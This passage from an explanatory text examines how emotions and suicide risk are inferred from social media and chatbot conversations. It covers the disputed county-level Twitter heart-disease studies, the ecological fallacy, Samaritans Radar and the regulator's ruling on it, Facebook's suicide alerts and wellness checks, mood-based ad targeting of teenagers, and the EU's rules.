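The expected pattern was clear in the North but absent in the South, where positive words were associated with slightly more deaths. If living in an angry community damages people's hearts, there is no obvious reason why it would do so only in the North.

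Single words also had a large influence. At first, counties that used more words from the positive relationships dictionary had more deaths, the opposite of what was expected. Eichstaedt and colleagues traced this to "love", which made up over a third of the dictionary's matches and mostly referred to things, not people. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.02. Brown and Coyne replied that "hate" made up an even larger share of the negative dictionary's matches. When they removed "hate", the correlation with heart disease, allowing for income and education, fell from 0.11 to zero. They did not have the tweets, so they could not check whether "hate" also mostly referred to things.

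Brown and Coyne also questioned the death rates. Recorded deaths from this form of heart disease varied almost 14-fold between counties, from 13 per 100,000 people in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to 185 in Richmond County, New York, while cancer deaths varied only threefold. They suggested that some of the difference might come from how local doctors filled in death certificates.

### The authors' reply

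Eichstaedt told The Psychologist that suicide is "a weird variable". It is much rarer than heart disease and more common in rural areas, perhaps because of isolation and gun ownership. When he and his colleagues took account of a county's altitude and rural population, the correlations between tweets and suicide disappeared. Brown and Coyne were not surprised, because they had never believed that tweets predict suicide. They argued that anyone with enough variables can find such correlations.

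A reviewer quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* thought the reply had weakened the critics' case. The reviewer considered the evidence for a link with heart disease stronger than the evidence for a link with suicide, because the suicide link had disappeared after two adjustments and Brown and Coyne had not tested it by cross-validation.

This is a good defence of the trained model, whose predictions Brown and Coyne had managed to reproduce. The model also held up on new data. Members of the group later predicted heart disease deaths from tweets of 2012 and 2013, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 when they gave every user in a county equal weight. That answers another of Brown and Coyne's objections, that a few foul-mouthed people could determine the result for a small county. (In the original data, one county in New York had 9,271 uses of "fuck" and its variants, and one in Washington State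 had nine.)

The reply defends the dictionaries less well. If adjusting for altitude and rural population can remove the correlation between angry words and suicide, adjusting for other variables might remove the correlation between angry words and heart disease. The 2015 analysis of heart disease had adjusted only for income and education.

An accurate model may also have learned regional patterns rather than a community's psychology. People in neighbouring counties use similar slang and follow the same teams, and their doctors may fill in death certificates in similar ways. Because the researchers assigned counties to the training and test data at random, most test counties would have had neighbours in the training data. A model could then predict a county's death rate partly by using its vocabulary to identify its region. Testing the model on whole regions excluded from the training data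 would show how much this matters.

### The same word in different regions

In 2020, members of the group tested the dictionaries again, comparing 1.5 billion tweets from 1,208 counties with a more suitable measure, Gallup's telephone surveys of well-being, which had about 1.7 million respondents. Dictionary scores were inconsistent and could run opposite to the survey results, so that a county with more positive words appeared happier than its residents said they were. Trained models were much more reliable, with correlations of up to 0.64 with the survey results.

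The researchers attributed the dictionaries' failure to regional, cultural and social differences in how people use words. Suppose "love" makes up 2% of the words people write in County A and 1% in County B, because people in A customarily say they love their trucks, breakfasts and teams. All else being equal, a dictionary will rate A as happier even if its residents are less satisfied with their lives. Collecting more tweets won't correct this, because the custom affects all of them. Very common words distort the estimates most, and removing as few as three of them improved the estimates noticeably.

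A trained model gives each word whatever weight best fits its training examples, so even a cheerful word such as "love" gets a negative weight if it is more common among dissatisfied people. One of the models in the 2020 comparison was trained on data from Facebook users who had answered a questionnaire about their life satisfaction.

The disadvantage is that the weights may have nothing to do with emotion. In the heart disease study, words such as "skills", "service" and "conference" were typical of counties with fewer deaths. People who tweet about conferences tend to have professional jobs, so these words may simply indicate prosperity. That may not matter to a public health agency trying to predict where deaths will be high, but it is a problem for a researcher trying to measure happiness.

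Researchers have since extended the same approach to other causes of death. *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media* (2023) used 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million people. The tweets predicted opioid deaths better than demographic factors, access to health care, physical pain or psychological well-being. Negative emotions, boredom and talk of long working hours were associated with more deaths.

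### From counties to people

Even a sound relation between counties need not hold between the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is known as the *ecological fallacy*. Imagine two counties with 1,000 residents each:

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| People who post angry tweets | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, with heart disease | 4 (2%) | 20 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, with heart disease | 48 (6%) | 60 (10%) |
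| Heart disease in the whole county | 5.2% | 8% |

County B has more angry tweets and more heart disease than County A. Yet in both counties, the people who post angry tweets are less likely to be ill than their neighbours. This could happen if the angry users are mostly young, and if B is a poorer county where young people have more to be angry about and everyone's health is worse. Someone who used the county figures to pick out individuals at risk would choose the wrong people.

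In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart*, Eichstaedt explains that the method describes communities and cannot tell who will die. But in their paper, he and his colleagues convert the county-level correlation for angry words into a relative risk of 1.41 and call it comparable to the 1.22 that earlier research had found for angry individuals. In the invented example, County B's risk is 1.5 times County A's, yet an angry user's risk is about half that of other people (4% against 7.7% over both counties). Similar relative risks for counties and individuals are therefore not evidence that the same process produces both.

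It is also a fallacy to assume that what holds for individuals must hold for groups. Emotion words may be nearly useless for judging one person's mood, yet their use may still differ between places for reasons connected with health, such as poverty or the age of the people who tweet. The weak correlations in individuals therefore don't refute the county predictions, but they make it less likely that the predictions work by measuring how people feel.

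## Samaritans Radar and Facebook's suicide alerts: inference put to use

Most of the researchers described so far only reported how accurate their models were. Some charities and companies have alerted other people about users their software flagged. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, did this with Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users that it launched in October 2014 and withdrew nine days later. Facebook has run a system for detecting suicide risk since 2017, and its staff can ask the emergency services to visit a user.

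### How Samaritans Radar worked

Samaritans Radar was free, and anyone on Twitter could sign up. It scanned the tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for phrases such as "help me" and "hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried about it. Subscribers who said yes could read advice on how to offer support. Radar did not notify the person who had written the tweet. By 2 November, it had 3,000 subscribers and was tracking 1.64 million accounts, or about 550 per subscriber, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014).

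Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that Samaritans knew of people who had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and gone on to kill themselves. The app was meant to give people a second chance to see such tweets from their friends. Samaritans' launch announcement also cited a 2013 American study that had found an association between suicide rates and tweets from users judged to be at risk. But such an association, like the county figures for heart disease, can't show whether a particular person who tweets "I hate myself" is in danger.

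Radar searched tweets for a list of phrases, so it could not distinguish a cry for help from a song lyric or a film quote. Only 4% of the tweets it flagged were genuine, according to a figure that Digiday attributes to The Register, a technology news site. That would mean 24 false alarms for every genuine alert. The figure is a rough indication at best, since the UK's data protection regulator later quoted it only as a media report. It also does not measure how many distressed people Radar missed because they used none of the phrases.

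### Why people with mental illness objected

Samaritans argued that Radar revealed nothing new, because subscribers could already see the tweets. Many people with mental illness disagreed. Someone with few followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect hardly anyone to notice, but Radar would email a subscriber the tweet with a warning. That subscriber might be a friend, or a stalker or bully who wanted to know when the writer was most vulnerable.

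In *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition to Twitter that gained 1,253 supporters, Short (2014) reported that people were already censoring their tweets or planning to leave. That would cut them off from friends who supported them online. Short also warned that some people had lost trust in Samaritans and might not phone its helpline in a crisis. Self-censorship would also have made Radar less accurate, because the people it was most important to find would have stopped using the phrases it searched for.

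Samaritans kept a list of those who had asked to opt out. At first only organisations could join it, and Samaritans opened it to individuals after the complaints began. People could opt out only if they knew that Radar existed, and Samaritans then had to keep a record of their names.

These objections might have come up earlier if Samaritans had tested the app on different people. The charity spent a year developing it and ran a large trial, but most of the testers had some connection with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed.

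### The regulator's letter

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November 2014 and apologised a week later. On 19 December the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sent the charity its legal assessment. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the assessment in full.

Samaritans had argued that it was not legally responsible for the data and that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The regulator rejected both arguments. Radar was processing personal data because it stored users' identification numbers and the tweets it had flagged, and Samaritans had decided how and why that data was processed. Some of the tweets very probably contained information about people's mental health, which the law protected more strictly.

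The regulator accepted that people had published the tweets themselves, but wrote that organisations must still use public information fairly. Few people would expect a tweet to trigger an email from Samaritans about their state of mind. Such an email also carries more weight than the tweet, and some of these emails would name people who were not in distress. The regulator therefore treated accuracy as a legal matter, and doubted that a system with a 4% success rate could be fair. It concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and probably broke the Data Protection Act, though nobody had complained of actual harm.

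Another possible defence for Samaritans was that the processing was necessary to protect someone's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) argues that this exception covers matters of life and death, such as giving a hospital the medical history of a road accident victim. An app that mostly flagged people who were in no danger could hardly qualify. Samaritans closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

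### What Facebook's software looks for

Facebook expanded its suicide prevention work after several people broadcast their suicides on its live video service in early 2017. Its engineers also began with a list of phrases, but the list matched sentences such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported as worrying, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as labels.

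Facebook's engineers had few examples of real suicidal posts and an almost unlimited supply of ordinary ones. A classifier can separate those two groups by learning that words like "kill" and "die" are rare in ordinary posts, but that doesn't help it recognize the homework joke as harmless. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the engineers got better results with a smaller set of harmless examples, made up of posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged no cause for concern. Many of these were jokes and exaggerations, so the classifier had to learn what distinguished them from serious posts.

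The software also analyzes the comments below a post. "Tell me where you are" suggests an emergency, while "I'm here for you" tends to appear under less urgent posts. Another program combines the scores for the post and its comments with details such as the day and time, because experts consider suicidal thoughts common in the early hours and on Sundays. Text accounts for about 80% of the weight in the best version, according to Facebook (2018).

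Friends' comments provide context that a word list lacks, because friends know how the writer usually talks. But the software has less information when nobody replies, so it may work worst for isolated people.

If a post scores high enough, a trained reviewer reads it. The reviewer can have Facebook show the writer a helpline number or a suggestion to contact a friend. In the most serious cases, a specialist team asks the police or another emergency service to carry out a *wellness check*, a visit to see whether the person is safe. Radar had no such review, so it sent an email for every match.

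### What Facebook has published about accuracy

In 2017 a Facebook product manager said that the software was more accurate than users' own reports, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017). The engineers' detailed description gives neither precision nor recall. It says only that they combined several classifiers to make recall as high as possible, which leaves the reviewers to weed out false alarms. The company has mostly published counts of its contacts with emergency services:

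| Announced | Number | Cases included |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks in a month | Those the software detected |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 wellness checks since the start | Those the software detected |
| November 2018 | About 3,500 people in a year | Not specified |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 referrals in the previous year | Posts on Facebook and Instagram |

These figures show how often Facebook raised the alarm, but not how often it was right. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) gives a slightly more informative figure. Between August and October 2020, the software detected more than 80% of the American accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services. It therefore probably found some people whom no user would have reported, though in other cases it may only have found them sooner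 than their friends would have.

The training labels limit what the software can learn. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, the health law scholar Mason Marks points out that Facebook has no data on who went on to attempt suicide, so the labels record what users and reviewers took to be suicide risk. They are proxies, like the public statements of diagnosis in the depression studies.

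Facebook has little information about what happened afterwards against which to check the reviewers' judgement. A spokeswoman told Marks that first responders usually keep the outcome of a wellness check confidential. The company told The New York Times that, for privacy reasons, it did not track outcomes (*In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, 2018).

Researchers with medical records can make this comparison. Marks describes a study of 5,167 adults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in which a model predicted first suicide attempts with an AUC of 0.82 a week ahead and 0.75 about two years ahead. But such models made so many errors that hospitals mainly used them for research.

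Even a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts could not tell who would attempt suicide. In 2015, 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide, and about 1.4 million of them, roughly one in seven, attempted it. Most of the people such a detector flagged would therefore not have made an attempt that year. They might still have welcomed a helpline number, but the case for sending the police to all of them is much weaker.

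### Speed and police visits

The main argument for Facebook's system is that it can find people quickly when others cannot. In May 2018 a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was streaming a suicide attempt. Two people called the police but couldn't say where he was. Facebook gave the police the coordinates of his phone, and officers found him and took him to hospital. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) states that reports the software marked as urgent reached the authorities twice as fast as others.

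The New York Times obtained police reports for four cases, including the one in Rock Hill. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, officers reached a man shortly after 5:16 a.m., too late to save him, and Facebook called about him at 6:09. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager when Facebook called, and she survived.

In the fourth case, a woman in Ohio had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. She told the officer who found her that she was not suicidal, but he insisted that she go to hospital for an evaluation and drove her there. This may have been a false alarm, or she may have denied her intentions to avoid being taken away. Even with a police report, it is hard to tell whether an alert was correct. The Times also does not attribute any of the four calls to the software rather than to a report from another user.

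Some experts worry that the visits cause harm. Marks notes that suicide risk is higher shortly after people enter or leave a psychiatric hospital, and argues that unnecessary confinement could increase it. He also describes police shootings during such visits. In a 2014 case that did not involve Facebook, Dallas officers killed Jason Harrison, who had schizophrenia and was holding a small screwdriver, after his mother asked them to help take him to hospital.

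Milder responses can backfire too. Researchers quoted by Scientific American found that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report anything again. There is also little evidence that hotlines save lives.

Facebook users could avoid the screening only by ceasing to post or deleting their accounts. Marks wants regulators to treat it as medical practice and require evidence that it is safe and effective. Facebook denied that it was health screening. John Draper, director of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, praised the company's work, though the organisation that runs the Lifeline had received money from Facebook.

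Without data on outcomes, neither side can show whether the calls do more good than harm. False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. The US Department of Veterans Affairs screens veterans' medical records for suicide risk and offers appointments and other services to those at high risk. It has also compared deaths, and early results showed fewer among veterans in the programme than among others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

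### The European exception

Facebook left the European Union out of the system from the start. In 2020 Instagram's head of policy for Europe said this was because the software might count as "making a judgement on someone's mental health", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. In early 2019, according to The Journal, Facebook had asked the Irish data protection regulator about expanding the system. The regulator "strongly cautioned" the company against its first proposal because it was concerned about safeguards, according to GDPR.Report (2020).

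From November 2020 Facebook used part of the technology in the EU. The software could make a post less visible, or delete it if it detected a rule violation with very high confidence. Oddly, it could not send the post to a reviewer, who might have responded if it was a cry for help.

The UK had the same restriction until April 2022, when Facebook reached an understanding with the government and the regulator. The EU was still an exception then. *Suicide prevention*, the current description from Facebook's parent company, Meta, says the company uses the technology to get people help "in many countries" but does not list them.

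### Teenagers' moods and advertising

Advertisers are also interested in inferences about distress. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) describes a leaked 23-page Facebook document about identifying "moments when young people need a confidence boost", including when Australians as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure". SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) reports that Facebook confirmed the document was real. The document apparently explained how Facebook could work out young people's moods from their posts, pictures and other activity.

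Facebook called the article misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The company said the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used them to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

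If that is right, advertisers learned about the moods of groups but could not identify an unhappy teenager. But inferences about mood that were far too unreliable for a clinic could still be profitable in advertising, because an advertiser loses very little by showing a product to the wrong teenager.

### Distress in conversations with chatbots

People now also tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society.

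With so many users, a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 would report 800,000 suicidal people a week even if there were none. If it missed half of the real cases, the true number could be far higher than the estimate. The figures are also based on what people wrote, so they might include someone drafting a novel and would miss someone who hid their intentions.

Most of the published checks test whether ChatGPT responds well to people in distress, which is a different question. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and says its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In OpenAI's tests, the share of responses that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 27% to 92% for psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health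 conversations*. Independent clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older GPT-4o, according to KTNV.

OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The results also cannot confirm the 0.15% estimate, because a good answer to a test message does not show how many real users are suicidal. Checking the estimate would require clinicians to assess a sample of users, including some whom the software had not flagged.

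OpenAI has also acknowledged that some content got past its safeguards because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. It has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over several messages (which it calls "a difficult, long-term challenge") and on tests that simulate long conversations. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* similarly warns that chatbots may fail to notice when people conceal suicidal thoughts.

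In July 2026 Meta began to alert parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Like Radar, the system sends someone else a message about the writer, but only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools get these alerts, and a person reviews every flagged conversation first. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). It is also building a way to contact the emergency services about users of any age. More than 75 clinicians reviewed the chatbot's replies to teenagers, but the announcement gives no figures for how accurately the software detects risk.

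### Whether the EU's AI Act covers text

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires companies that use emotion recognition elsewhere to tell the people exposed to it. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. So under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from the content of what they write.

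Software that checks a post or chat message for signs of despair is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act, though software that detected despair in a user's voice could be. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities because of their age, but only if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover advertising aimed at insecure teenagers. The GDPR still sets the stricter limits on inferences from text, since it protects information about a person's health even when a company has inferred it from other information.
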